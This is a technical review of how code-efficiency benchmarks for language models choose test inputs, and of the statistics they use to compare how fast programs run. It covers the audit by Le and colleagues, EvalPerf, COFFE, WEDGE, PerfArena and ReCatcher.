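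The team also counted a task as not significant if the supposedly faster solution passed fewer tests than the ordinary one, or if any run timed out. This rule would include a task where the ordinary solution ran past 300 seconds and the other finished in one, despite the large improvement. That probably didn't happen on lists of six numbers, but the team doesn't report how many failures or timeouts there were.

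The effect sizes suggest that few of the 1,444 pairs were true ties. If most pairs had been equally fast and their timings independent, chance alone would have produced about 70 significant results with a small or medium Cliff's delta, but the audit found two.

Slower solutions and failures could explain part of this shortfall, but they can't easily explain all of it, because the manual reading implies that over 400 of the pairs were identical or only tidied and so should have run equally fast. If the team always timed the "faster" solution second, on a processor that was warming up, that solution would have looked slower even when the code was the same. A clock too coarse to register microsecond differences would also have kept the "faster" solution from measuring faster by chance. Neither explanation is established, but the pattern is a reason not to treat the 94% as a measurement of equal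 speed.

Even with ideal timings, a null result would not prove that two programs are equally fast. A study has to report a confidence interval for the difference to support that claim. An interval from −1% to 1% would rule out any large difference on the inputs tested, but one from −20% to 20% would not.

#### Were the faster solutions faster?

EffiBench supplies 1,000 of the 1,538 tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote its "faster" solutions. There was little reason to expect them to beat the popular forum answers that serve as EffiBench's ordinary solutions. When they didn't, it may have been because the code was no faster, rather than because the test inputs failed to reveal a difference.

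The headline figure doesn't depend on EffiBench, though. Without it, 38 of 538 solutions (7.1%) were measurably faster. Mercury's faster solutions came from past LeetCode submissions, and a human expert wrote ENAMEL's. Le and colleagues say that people also optimised EvalPerf's, but Liu and colleagues say they collected their reference solutions by sampling 21 open language models and keeping programs of varying efficiency.

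The audit team also timed programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, against the ordinary solutions on the same original tests. Claude's programs were significantly faster on 150 tasks, compared with 94 for the benchmarks' own faster solutions. On Mercury the figures were 44 and 11. Mercury's inputs were therefore demanding enough to reveal a speedup on at least 44 tasks, and on many of those the solution labelled as faster wasn't measurably faster. However, 90% of Claude's programs showed no significant speedup, so many inputs may still be too small to reveal a difference.

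All the timings in Le and colleagues' audit come from one desktop computer, and the audit did not check whether the same tasks would be successful on other machines. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, an audit of benchmarks for speeding up existing code bases, replayed the official improvements for 740 tasks on four types of machine.

### Which inputs the audit used

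ENAMEL and EvalPerf each have small inputs for checking correctness and much larger ones for measuring speed. For an exercise on Fibonacci numbers, ENAMEL checks correctness with n up to 10 and measures speed with n up to 10,000. EvalPerf doubles the scale of an input until a correct solution reaches a limit of 20 seconds or 16 GB of memory. Le and colleagues say only that they used the inputs each benchmark supplies, which could mean either kind.

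Several details suggest that they used the correctness tests for ENAMEL:

- The longest list for the three-number exercise had six numbers. Qiu and colleagues list that exercise among their hard problems, and their heavier inputs are meant to separate algorithms by speed. Six numbers could not do that.
- The audit covers 164 ENAMEL tasks, the full size of HumanEval. Qiu and colleagues kept only 142, so ENAMEL has no heavy inputs for the other 22.
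- The software page for *ENAMEL* offers the generated test cases as a separate download, so it would be easy to run the exercises without them.

The evidence about EvalPerf is less direct. The small nested lists in the item-counting task look like ordinary correctness tests. Liu and colleagues also accepted a task only if its heavy input separated correct solutions into at least four groups, with instruction counts differing by more than 20% between neighbouring groups. The slowest solution to every task must therefore need about twice as many instructions as the fastest. With differences that large, a success rate of 13.56% would be surprisingly low unless many of the ordinary solutions were already among the fast ones.

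On the other hand, Le and colleagues suggest that EvalPerf's computationally intensive inputs may partly explain its higher success rate, so they may have believed they were using those inputs. They also used 118 tasks, close to EvalPerf's 121, which suggests that they started from its selection. The small lists still make it more likely that they used correctness tests, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

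If that reading is right, the results for ENAMEL and EvalPerf show that correctness tests usually fail to reveal a speedup, even on tasks chosen because a faster solution exists. They don't show that either benchmark fails when researchers use it as intended. An experiment by Liu and colleagues points to the same weakness in correctness tests. They took the most demanding input for each task from EvalPlus, which had greatly extended the tests of HumanEval and MBPP, and applied their own selection rules. Only 25 tasks qualified, compared with 121 when they used their own heavy inputs.

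The criticism applies more directly to EffiBench and Mercury, because researchers time models' programs on those benchmarks' own tests. Qiu and colleagues had already objected that the tests in both are mostly random. Random inputs can be easy even when they are large. Suppose a program searches for a short text of m characters inside a long one of n characters by trying every position. In random text, most attempts fail after a character or two, so the work grows roughly as n + m. If both texts consist almost entirely of the letter "a", each attempt can run for nearly m characters, and the work grows as n times m.

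### When unit-test inputs are enough

Small inputs are the right choice when the program will process small inputs in production. If a web service calls a function millions of times a day on lists of six numbers, the three nested loops may be the better code. The researcher should time many calls in a row inside one process, as PerfArena does, so that start-up time doesn't hide the difference.

Small unit-test inputs can also reveal very large differences in how running time grows. A simple recursive program for the 30th Fibonacci number makes about 2.7 million function calls, while a loop does about 30 additions. That difference should be visible even with 20 milliseconds of start-up time. Small inputs can also reveal time or memory use that doesn't depend on input size, such as loading a large library the program doesn't need. They may therefore be a reasonable first check for a tool such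 as ReCatcher, which compares code from two models and measures time on unit-test inputs.

A reliable difference on unit-test inputs holds for inputs of that size and kind. Whether it holds for larger inputs depends on the algorithms, since the program that is more efficient on small inputs may be less efficient on large ones. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence, and it doesn't show that two models write equally efficient code for large inputs.

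A researcher can easily check whether a set of inputs is demanding enough by timing a solution known to be slow against one known to be fast, after reading both to make sure that they differ. If the two take about the same time on those inputs, a tie between two models is weak evidence that their code is equally fast.

The researcher can also double the size of an input and see whether the time changes. With start-up included, program A from the earlier example takes 20.006 milliseconds on 10 items and 20.009 on 20. Nearly all of that time is start-up, so the researcher learns almost nothing about how A would perform on a long list.

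## Experiments with heavier and better chosen inputs

Larger inputs often reveal a difference between two programs that small inputs do not. But a large input can still be easy to process, and an input that slows one program may not slow another. Researchers have tried several ways of choosing inputs that reveal differences in time and memory use, and most of these methods now use a language model for at least part of the work.

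### Large inputs that are easy

The text search described earlier, an example from Qiu and colleagues, shows how much the work a program does can differ between two inputs of the same size. Suppose the long text has 100,000 letters and the short one has 1,000. If both are random, the program that tries every position makes about 103,000 comparisons. If the long text is all "a" and the short one is 999 "a"s followed by a "b", the program makes 1,000 comparisons at each of the 99,001 starting positions, or about 99 million.

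A better algorithm, which never goes back in the long text, needs at most roughly 200,000 comparisons in either case. It would show no advantage on the random texts, and making the long text ten times longer wouldn't help, because the work of both programs would grow tenfold.

For ENAMEL, Qiu and colleagues had ChatGPT draft an input generator for each problem. A human expert then added any bad cases that random inputs would miss. On these inputs, 27 of HumanEval+'s own solutions exceeded the time limit.

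If inputs are so demanding that only the best program can finish in time, a decent program and a terrible one both get zero. ENAMEL therefore tests each program at several input sizes under the same time limit. The sizes for the Fibonacci exercise are as follows.

| Largest n | Slowest kind of program meant to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 (correctness check) | Simple recursion, whose calls grow exponentially |
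| 30 | A loop with about n steps |
| 9,000 | Repeated squaring of a matrix, with about log n steps |
| 10,000 | A doubling method, also with about log n steps but less work in each |

The last step up is only 11%, so a modest timing error could change whether a program passes it. The other steps separate the algorithms clearly. But an expert had to choose each set of sizes, which is hard to do for thousands of problems.

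### Having a model write the generator

For EvalPerf, Liu and colleagues had a model write a short function that produces the input, because a list of a million numbers, for example, wouldn't fit in the model's output. The function takes one number, the scale, and should return a more demanding input as the scale rises.

The prompt contains a correct solution and a few worked examples. Each example includes reasoning about the input format, how time and memory grow, and what kind of input would make the solution use a lot of either. For a program that tests whether a number is prime, that input is a large prime, so the example generator starts at the scale and counts down until it reaches a prime.

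The team asked DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model, to write 16 input generators per task and discarded the broken ones. They then repeatedly doubled the scale of the inputs until some known correct solution hit the time or memory limit.

Under that stopping rule, one very slow solution can keep the inputs small for all the others. Suppose the scale is n in the Fibonacci exercise. Simple recursion makes about 7 million calls at n = 32 and about 34 trillion at n = 64, so the doubling would stop at n = 32. A loop does only about 32 additions at that size, so a better algorithm could save little time. ENAMEL avoids this problem by using several sizes, so the slow program drops out while the others continue.

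#### Which tasks survive

Some tasks can't distinguish fast programs from slow ones, however large the input is. Liu and colleagues started with 563 tasks and kept the 342 for which they had at least ten correct solutions. From these, they kept only the tasks where every solution executed more than 10,000 instructions, about as many as it takes to print "hello world", and where the solutions fell into at least four groups by instruction count.

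To form the groups, they sort the solutions from slowest to fastest and start a new group wherever the count falls by more than

20% + √(10,000 / instruction count of the slower solution).

The threshold is 21% at 100 million instructions and 30% at one million. Below about 15,600 instructions it exceeds 100%, so no split is possible. The higher threshold for short runs keeps small, unreliable differences from creating groups.

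With the EvalPlus inputs, 25 tasks met both requirements, compared with 121 with the new generators. Most of this difference came from the requirement for four groups of solutions. The hardest EvalPlus inputs met the instruction requirement on 204 tasks, not far below the 271 for the generated inputs, but only 12% of those 204 tasks also had four groups of solutions, compared with 45% of the 271. On most tasks where the EvalPlus inputs made programs execute enough instructions, the solutions all did about the same amount of work.

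#### A score based on known solutions

EvalPerf also uses the groups to compute its score. Suppose the known solutions to a task form four groups, and the benchmark keeps the slowest solution in each group to represent it.

| Group | Share of known solutions | Running total | Representative's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 10% | 10% | 100 million |
| Second | 40% | 50% | 40 million |
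| Third | 30% | 80% | 20 million |
| Fastest | 20% | 100% | 5 million |

A new program that executes 15 million instructions beats the first three representatives, so it gets a score of 80. A program that executes 4 million instructions gets a score of 100, and one that executes 120 million gets zero. A second version of the score ignores how many solutions each group contains, so it would give the first program 75 for beating three of the four groups.

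Liu and colleagues prefer the group score to an average speedup because a single task can dominate the average. If model A's code is half as fast as model B's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one, its average speedup is 1.495, so A looks faster. The geometric mean is 0.53, which would also rank A as slower, but the group score limits how much any one task can contribute.

The score is also capped at 100, even for a program that needs only a tenth of the instructions of every known solution. The known solutions came from 21 open models released in 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4 Turbo already scored about 90 in 2024. Newer models' scores therefore have little room to differ unless someone adds faster reference solutions.

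The scores are easy to reproduce. The team ran the benchmark on four machines, from a desktop to a 48-core server, and the coefficient of variation of a model's score never exceeded 0.4%. Part of this stability comes from the benchmark counting instructions rather than measuring time, so it doesn't show that the programs would rank the same by execution time on all four machines.

### Keeping large inputs valid

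Larger inputs are more likely to break a task's rules. If a program expects the side lengths of a right triangle, three large random numbers are almost certainly invalid. For COFFE, Peng and colleagues first had a model write these rules as assertions in the reference solution. An assertion is a line that stops the program if a condition, such as n being greater than zero, is false. The model added one assertion at a time, and the team kept it only if the existing correctness tests still passed.

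The model then writes the stress inputs as code. For a single function, a short Python expression for each argument is usually enough, and one line can produce a million random numbers. For a complete program, the model writes a function that builds the whole input, because the program may read a number that determines how many more lines to read.

Sometimes an input conflicts with an assertion because the assertion is wrong. After five conflicts with the same assertion, a model is given another prompt to decide whether the assertion or the input is wrong, and that one is rewritten. The reference solution ran without failing on nearly 99% of the final inputs. For complete programs, the rate was between 65% and 95% with three simpler ways of prompting a model.

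That figure shows only that the inputs are valid. To test whether they are also useful, Peng and colleagues ran the 20 programs per problem that they had sampled from Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o on each set of inputs. More variation in the instruction counts means that the inputs separate the programs better.

| Programs | Original tests | Three simpler methods | COFFE's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions, Llama 3.1 | 19.05% | 20.69–22.86% | 27.26% |
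| Single functions, GPT-4o | 21.35% | 20.61–22.21% | 28.20% |
| Complete programs, Llama 3.1 | 15.73% | 12.02–15.54% | 17.60% |
| Complete programs, GPT-4o | 12.99% | 8.95–13.17% | 14.79% |

Since instruction counts barely change between runs, these differences aren't noise. COFFE's inputs raised the variation in all four rows, though by less than two percentage points for complete programs. The simpler methods mostly lowered the variation for complete programs, so inputs meant to stress the programs separated them less well than the original tests did, possibly because reading a very long input takes every program about the same amount of work.

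The way the team chose its final inputs may also have limited the gain. They generated 20 per problem and kept the five with the highest instruction counts. This could favor an input that makes every program do the same large amount of work over a lighter one that separates good algorithms from bad ones. Choosing the inputs on which known solutions varied most would have suited the purpose better.

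### Searching for what makes a program slow

The hardest input often depends on the program. A quicksort that always uses the first item to split the list makes about 156,000 comparisons on average to sort 10,000 items in random order. If the items are in reverse order, it makes nearly 50 million. Another sorting program might sort the reversed list quickly.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* that models are better at identifying what makes code slow than at working out which input would cause it. It is easy to say that quicksort is slow on a reversed list, but much harder to find an input that produces a reversed list when the call to quicksort is deep inside a program. Their system, WEDGE, leaves finding the input to an automatic search.

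1. WEDGE runs the program on its existing tests and picks two similar inputs, one of which takes many more instructions than the other.
2. It counts how often each line runs on both. A model uses the counts to explain the difference and state conditions under which the program would be slow.
3. The model adds those conditions to the program as checks.
4. A fuzzer, a tool that keeps altering inputs and saves those that reach new parts of the code, runs for an hour. Each check creates a new branch, so the fuzzer saves an input that meets the condition and builds on it. The model also writes the rules for altering inputs, to keep most of them valid.
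5. The team discards inputs that break the task's rules or on which known correct solutions disagree, and keeps the ten that run longest on each program.

In one of their examples, the program must decide whether ax + by = c for some non-negative whole numbers x and y. The task allows a and b up to 100 and c up to 10,000. The program tries pairs of x and y in turn, each up to 10,000, and stops at the first match. The largest allowed values, a = b = 100 and c = 10,000, are an easy case, because the program finds a match at x = 0 and y = 100 after about a hundred tries. With a = 2, b = 4 and c = 9,999, it has to try every pair, because the left side is always even and so never equals c.

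Yang and colleagues tested the method on 33,020 C++ programs for 154 contest problems. They compared each program's instruction count on the new inputs with its count on the tests that came with the problem.

| Method | Average slowdown | Median slowdown | Programs it slowed the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEDGE | 363 times | 1.65 times | 59% |
| Asking a model directly for a generator | 275 times | 1.52 times | 15% |
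| EvalPerf's method, slowest solution as reference | 146 times | 1.63 times | 12% |
| EvalPerf's method, random solution as reference | 166 times | 1.54 times | 14% |

The average slowdown is more than twice as large with WEDGE's inputs as with those from EvalPerf's method, but the medians are almost the same. A minority of programs with very large slowdowns must account for most of the difference in averages. For half the programs, even WEDGE's inputs caused a slowdown of less than 1.65 times relative to the original tests. However, the median instruction count was 75 million with WEDGE and about 45 million with EvalPerf's method, so WEDGE's advantage may extend beyond a few extreme cases.

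The conditions themselves seem to matter. Without them, the same fuzzer had a median slowdown of 0.99, so its inputs were typically no harder than the original tests. In a separate check of 810 programs, inputs that met the conditions took 38.6 times as long on average as inputs that didn't.

However, WEDGE needs an hour of search and a series of model prompts for each program it targets. It also needs existing tests to start from, and its fuzzer can't alter inputs larger than 10 MB. A method that only scales up the input may work better for problems that become hard at very large sizes.

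### Repairing the tests that fail

Le and colleagues tried a simpler approach after finding that the original tests revealed a speedup in only 6.11% of benchmark tasks. A model receives the problem and the ordinary solution, and writes five tests with inputs that should make inefficient code run longer. The team runs the tests on that solution. If a test fails, they use a second prompt to turn the error message into a short diagnosis with the cause and the faulty line, and a third to get a corrected test. The diagnosis takes up less space than the error message, which may contain a huge input.

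Each group of five tests gets up to three rounds of repair. After two groups, all ten tests run together, and those that still fail get up to five more rounds. The team discards any that fail after that.

They applied this to 1,345 tasks on which the benchmark's "faster" solution had not been measurably faster. These were the 209 tasks where human readers had found a plausible improvement and the 1,136 that nobody had read. They again ran both solutions 30 times and used the same statistical test.

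| Tasks that now showed a speedup | With DeepSeek-V3.1 | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| New method, 209 tasks read by hand | 94 (45.0%) | 102 (48.8%) |
| New method, all 1,345 tasks | 323 (24.0%) | 342 (25.4%) |
| COFFE's method, all 1,345 tasks | 27 (2.0%) | 6 (0.4%) |

The two models wrote tests that gave similar results, so the method doesn't seem to depend on either model in particular. It worked best on ENAMEL, where 60% of the unread tasks showed a speedup with DeepSeek's tests. On EffiBench only 15% did, which fits the earlier doubt that many of its "faster" solutions are really faster.

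Bigger inputs sometimes revealed only a constant-factor difference in speed. In the EffiBench task of finding the longest stretch of text without a repeated character, the new tests raise the maximum length from ten characters to a million. Both solutions do work proportional to the text's length, but the faster one does less for each character, and over a million characters that saving is large enough to measure.

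The comparison with COFFE's method needs more caution, because Le and colleagues ran it themselves and were promoting their own method. The COFFE figures are also strangely low. Even if the solutions were equally fast, chance should have produced about 67 significant results, but COFFE's method with GPT-4o produced six. As in the original audit, failures, timeouts or an unexplained bias may be responsible, so the figures are weak evidence of how well COFFE's inputs distinguish faster programs from slower ones when everything runs properly.

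The new method also misses some real speedups. In one task, the ordinary solution has a main function that calls a helper, and the model wrote its tests for the helper. The faster solution doesn't have that helper, so the tests couldn't run on it. The same calculation would have worked as a test if the model had called the main function instead.

### What happens to the models' results

Le and colleagues then timed code written by three models from 2024 and 2025 against the ordinary solutions to all 1,538 tasks. The table shows how many of each model's programs were measurably faster.

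| Model | Original tests | Tests by DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tests by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 (9.8%) | 680 (44.2%) | 698 (45.4%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 96 (6.2%) | 396 (25.7%) | 402 (26.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 (5.2%) | 274 (17.8%) | 262 (17.0%) |

The three models performed similarly on the original tests. They ranked in the same order on the heavier tests, but Claude's lead over Gemini grew from under 5 percentage points to more than 26. Someone who read only the original results could easily have concluded that the choice of model made little difference to speed.

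The percentages cover every task, including any on which a model's program failed, so they mix correctness with speed. They also don't measure how much faster the programs were, and with a million-character input and 30 runs, even a small speedup can be statistically significant.

The comparison to the ordinary solution may also be biased. The model that wrote the tests was given that solution and looked for inputs that would slow down inefficient code. Those inputs may be unusually slow for the ordinary solution, which would make programs that work differently look better than they are. The comparison between the three models is more reliable, since the tests weren't designed around any of their programs.

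The same concern applies to WEDGE, which keeps the inputs that run longest on a given program. If that program is the one a model was asked to improve, the comparison favours the model's rewrite. Yang and colleagues used WEDGE's inputs to re-test three versions of Code Llama 13B that the PIE team had trained to speed up C++ programs. Measured by instruction count, the version trained on all of PIE's data had an average speedup of 1.21 on the original tests, the lowest of the three, and 3.01 on the new ones, the highest. Measured by elapsed time, that version was already the best on the original tests, and its speedup rose only from 1.32 to 1.38.

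To compare two models fairly, a researcher could search for inputs that make each model's program run slowly or use a lot of memory, then run both programs on the combined set.

### A small set that stands for many

Rua and colleagues had 9,188 test cases for their 99 LeetCode problems, too many to measure for 13 models in seven languages. They looked for a small subset that would give nearly the same result as the full set, rather than for the hardest cases.

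They took at most 100 cases per problem and managed to profile 8,063. For each case, they ran a Python program repeatedly for 0.3 seconds and read six of the processor's counters: instructions, clock cycles, branches, wrongly predicted branches, cache accesses and cache misses. These readings, together with ratios such as instructions per cycle, form a fingerprint of the work the case causes.

Many of the readings rise and fall together, so the team condensed them into a few independent measures. They then grouped cases with similar values on these measures and kept the most central case from each group, along with the one that used the most energy. If that left fewer than five cases for a problem, they added the ones least like those already chosen. The final set has 501 cases, about 6% of the total.

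PerfArena weights each remaining case by how many of the original cases it represents, but a heavy case can still dominate the weighted average time. If the heaviest of 100 cases resembles no other, its weight is 1%. If it also takes 1,000 times as long as each of the others, it contributes about 91% of the average.

To check how the reduction affected the results, the team measured ten problems in Python and C++ on all the profiled cases. This gave 1,560 comparisons between pairs of models. Only 1.5% of pairs switched order, and 85% of the comparisons of execution time kept the same outcome. Most of the others changed from a tie to a win or from a win to a tie. The full measurement used a single short run for each case, so some of these changes may be noise.

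The average times were less stable, differing by 4.1% for the typical program and by as much as 67% for others. The small set is therefore better for ranking programs than for estimating how long they take.

Its other weakness is that it uses one program's behaviour to choose inputs for every program. If the profiled program uses merge sort, it behaves much the same on a reversed list as on any other list of the same length, so the reduction may drop the reversed list. A quicksort written by a model would then never be tested on the input that makes it slow. Keeping the case with the highest energy use doesn't prevent this, because that case also depends on the profiled program. The ten-problem check would catch the error only if it affected one of those ten problems.

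### From test inputs to production

Even a perfect summary of 8,063 test cases represents only those test cases. In production, some inputs arrive thousands of times a day and others never do. What matters for total running time is

average time = the sum, over all kinds of input, of (share of inputs × time per input).

Suppose program A takes 1 millisecond on ordinary inputs and 500 milliseconds on hard ones, while program B takes 2 milliseconds on everything. In a stress test, B would be 250 times as fast as A. In actual use, which program is faster on average depends on how common the hard inputs are.

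| Share of hard inputs | Average for A (ms) | Average for B (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

If fewer than one input in 500 is hard, A is the better choice on average. None of the experiments with stress inputs measured the share of hard inputs, so we can't use a result such as Claude's 45% to work out how much time its code would save.

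Hard inputs aren't always rare, though. The quicksort described earlier is as slow on a list already in order as on a reversed one, and programs often sort data that is already in order. Someone who wants to slow down a public website may also send it worst-case inputs. The average time isn't all that matters either, because a user whose request takes half a second still has to wait that long, even if the other 999 requests take a millisecond each.

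Peak memory depends even more on extreme inputs. A program that needs 50 MB on almost every input and 20 GB on one will crash on that one if the machine has 16 GB. Stress inputs are therefore a good guide to whether a program will fit in memory, provided they include inputs chosen for high memory use. These methods mostly didn't select for memory use. COFFE and WEDGE ranked inputs by instruction count, and Le and colleagues measured only time, but an input that keeps the processor busy for a minute may need hardly any memory.

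#### Workloads from real projects

Testing functions in isolation also leaves out much of what makes real software slow. Le and colleagues point to programs that wait for files, databases or networks, and to programs that coordinate several tasks at once. If a web request takes 100 milliseconds, with 90 in a database and 10 in a function that a model wrote, making the function ten times as fast only reduces the total to 91 milliseconds. But a tiny saving per call can add up when a server makes the call millions of times.

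Three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, use existing software projects. According to Rua and colleagues, they require a model to change a project's code so that it runs faster and still works correctly. This differs from writing a program from a description, but it involves inefficiencies that arise between functions, which an isolated exercise can't have.

The difficulty is again where the inputs come from. For GSO, according to Yang and colleagues, a model wrote the workloads after seeing a change that developers had made to speed up the project. Such a change is good evidence that the old code was slow on something people cared about. This ties the workloads to real use, unlike an input made of a million repetitions of "ab". Yang and colleagues object that a good workload is harder to write for a whole project than for a single function, because the model has to follow the effects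 of the change through many functions and much more text. A workload based on a known improvement is also likely to exercise the code that the developers changed, so a model that speeds up a different part of the project might get little credit for it.

A change to the code doesn't show how often users run that code, either. A team that wants to know which of two programs would take less total time in its own service can record a random sample of real calls and time both programs on them. The sample will contain common inputs in roughly the right proportions, but it can miss rare ones. A sample of 1,000 calls has about a 90% chance of missing an input that occurs once in 10,000 calls, so the team would still need stress inputs to find out whether such an input could exhaust the machine's memory.

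## One comparison of two models from start to finish

A team that already uses one code model may want to know whether a newer or cheaper one would write slower programs. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares Python code from the team's current model and a possible replacement on correctness, style, execution time and memory use. When the smaller GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o, the tool reported slower code on 80% of the tasks in one benchmark, but the procedure behind that figure leaves room for explanations other than slower code.

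### How the tool reaches a percentage

1. Each model writes ten programs for every task. Abbassi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, a setting that leaves little randomness in the output, so the ten are often nearly the same.
2. The tool runs the unit tests and discards wrong programs, since a fast wrong answer is no improvement. It measures a task only if both models wrote correct code for it.
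3. It runs each correct program five times and records the elapsed time and the memory that Python allocates, which it gets from tracemalloc.
4. For each task, a Mann–Whitney test compares all of one model's readings with all of the other's. The result is an improvement, a regression or no significant difference.
5. The tool divides the number of improvements, and the number of regressions, by the number of tasks in the whole benchmark.

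If all ten programs from each model pass, step 4 compares 50 readings with 50.

The division in step 5 makes the percentages hard to interpret. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, both models solve the same 40, and the replacement's code is slower on 30 of those. The tool reports a regression of 30%, although the replacement's code was slower on three-quarters of the tasks that both models solved. The other 70 tasks include ties and tasks that at least one model failed, and the percentage doesn't separate them.

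Users can supply large inputs for the measurements. Abbassi and colleagues had none, so they used the unit-test inputs of two benchmarks, HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. HumanEval+ has 164 short exercises, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that call functions from 139 software libraries. They acknowledge that unit tests don't fully capture performance bottlenecks.

### Results for six pairs of models

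All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Two pairs start from CodeLlama 7B and two from DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, both open models. One replacement for each was fine-tuned, or trained further, on exercises in the programming language Kotlin. The other is a merged model, which combines the original's parameters with those of other models. The last two pairs consist of OpenAI models.

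The first table shows the share of all tasks on which the replacement's code was significantly faster or slower.

| Change of model | HumanEval+, faster | HumanEval+, slower | BigCodeBench, faster | BigCodeBench, slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama to fine-tuned version | 26.22% | 0.61% | 9.74% | 11.93% |
| CodeLlama to merged version | 10.98% | 0.00% | 26.84% | 1.32% |
| DeepSeek-Coder to fine-tuned version | 46.34% | 0.61% | 32.54% | 8.16% |
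| DeepSeek-Coder to merged version | 48.17% | 1.22% | 34.82% | 5.53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 65.24% | 0.00% | 10.44% | 20.00% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | 0.61% | 80.49% | 21.14% | 15.35% |

These figures come from the paper's results table. In the paper's text, the 46.34% for fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder is described as a BigCodeBench result, but the table lists it under HumanEval+.

Abbassi and colleagues describe the GPT-4o-mini result as an 80% degradation in execution time. This means that its programs were slower, by an unstated amount, on 132 of the 164 tasks, not that they ran for 80% longer. On BigCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini's code was faster on 241 tasks and slower on 175, so a team that looked only at that benchmark might have preferred the smaller model.

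Memory use changed much less.

| Change of model | HumanEval+, less memory | HumanEval+, more memory | BigCodeBench, less memory | BigCodeBench, more memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama to fine-tuned version | 0.61% | 0.00% | 0.35% | 0.61% |
| CodeLlama to merged version | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.28% | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek-Coder to fine-tuned version | 0.61% | 1.83% | 1.23% | 0.61% |
| DeepSeek-Coder to merged version | 0.00% | 1.22% | 2.72% | 9.04% |
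| GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 0.61% | 0.00% | 0.96% | 0.88% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | 0.00% | 0.61% | 0.61% | 1.32% |

On HumanEval+, no pair differed in memory use on more than four tasks, but the inputs are so small that this is weak evidence about memory use on large inputs. The clearest difference was on BigCodeBench, where the merged DeepSeek-Coder's programs used more memory on 103 tasks and less on 31.

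### Asking a language model instead

Abbassi and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace the measurements by reading the code. To make the test hard, they chose two models with fairly similar results on HumanEval+, CodeLlama and its fine-tuned version. They gave GPT-4o-mini 318 pairs of correct programs, asked which program in each pair would run faster and which would use less memory, and repeated the questions five times. To check the answers, they ran each program ten times and compared the measurements with the Mann–Whitney test.

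The judge agreed with the measurements on 58% of pairs for time and 66% for memory, but its F1 score was only 0.15 for both. F1 combines precision (how often a given verdict is right) with recall (how often the judge gives that verdict when it is the right one). Abbassi and colleagues averaged these over the possible outcomes, so a judge that recognises only the most common outcome scores badly.

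The paper's average recall of 0.13 looks too low, though. There should be three possible outcomes, because either program can be better or there may be no difference. A judge that is right on 58% of all pairs must have a recall of at least 0.58 on one of the three, so its average recall can't be below 0.19. Perhaps the average included extra categories, such as unusable answers, or left out the most common outcome.

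The comparison also can't validate the measurements, because it uses them as the correct answers. If two programs were equally fast but the machine was busier during one set of runs, the judge would be marked wrong for correctly reporting no difference.

### Fifty readings that are not independent

The Mann–Whitney test assumes independent readings, but five readings of one program all share whatever makes that program fast or slow. Abbassi and colleagues don't discuss this, but a standard formula gives a rough idea of its effect:

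effective number of readings = total / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of readings per program and r is the share of the variation that lies between programs. If half the variation lies between programs, 50 readings are worth 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17. For two models whose programs are equally fast overall, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time would then do so about 26% of the time.

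If the ten programs are identical, r is zero and the formula gives the full 50. But all 50 readings may still come from a single session on the machine, and the formula does not account for the conditions they would share.

Treating repeated readings as independent is a common mistake. Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, surveyed 122 computer-systems papers from 2011. Very few mentioned repeating both the benchmark executions and the measurements within each execution, and those few all seemed to analyse the data as if it had only one level. Kalibera and Jones propose a statistical model with a separate level for each source of variation. A simpler remedy for ReCatcher would be to average the five readings of each program and run the test on the ten averages.

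That would also make the test less sensitive to tiny differences. With 50 readings on each side, a result is significant at the 0.05 level if one model has the lower time in about 61% of all pairings. With ten averages on each side, that share would have to be about 77%. Kalibera and Jones warn that with enough measurements a significance test will nearly always find a difference, however small. Because the ReCatcher paper reports no effect sizes for execution time, the code for a task that counts as slower could have lost 1% or 90% of its speed.

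The paper also doesn't mention any correction for running many tests. If the code were equally fast, a threshold of 0.05 could still produce about eight significant results on HumanEval+ and 57 on BigCodeBench by chance. Holm's correction would remove most of these false positives. However, chance can't explain 132 regressions out of 164 tasks, and false positives should be split about equally between regressions and improvements.

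### Nearly every difference in one direction

The six HumanEval+ comparisons contain 460 significant differences in time. All but five are in the same direction as the majority for that pair of models.

A better model could produce such a pattern, but these are mostly short exercises, on which two competent models should often write equally fast code. Which model's code is faster also depends on the benchmark. GPT-4o's code was faster than GPT-3.5's on 107 HumanEval+ tasks and slower on none, but on BigCodeBench it was faster on 119 tasks and slower on 228. BigCodeBench is a different kind of test, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they make it less likely that GPT-4o writes faster code in general.

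Another possible explanation is that conditions on the machine differed between measuring sessions, though this is an inference and the paper doesn't report it. Abbassi and colleagues don't state the order in which they ran the programs. If they ran all of one model's programs and then all of the other's, a small change in processor speed would affect every task in the same direction.

Even a small change between sessions can produce a significant result. Suppose both models write the same program for every task, readings vary by 5.65% (as they did for HumanEval solutions in COFFE), and the second session is 5% slower throughout. With 50 readings per session, the slowdown would be statistically significant on about 99% of tasks. Abbassi and colleagues measured performance in an isolated environment with no other processes running. Isolation reduces random noise but doesn't rule out a steady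 difference between sessions, and with less noise an even smaller difference would be significant.

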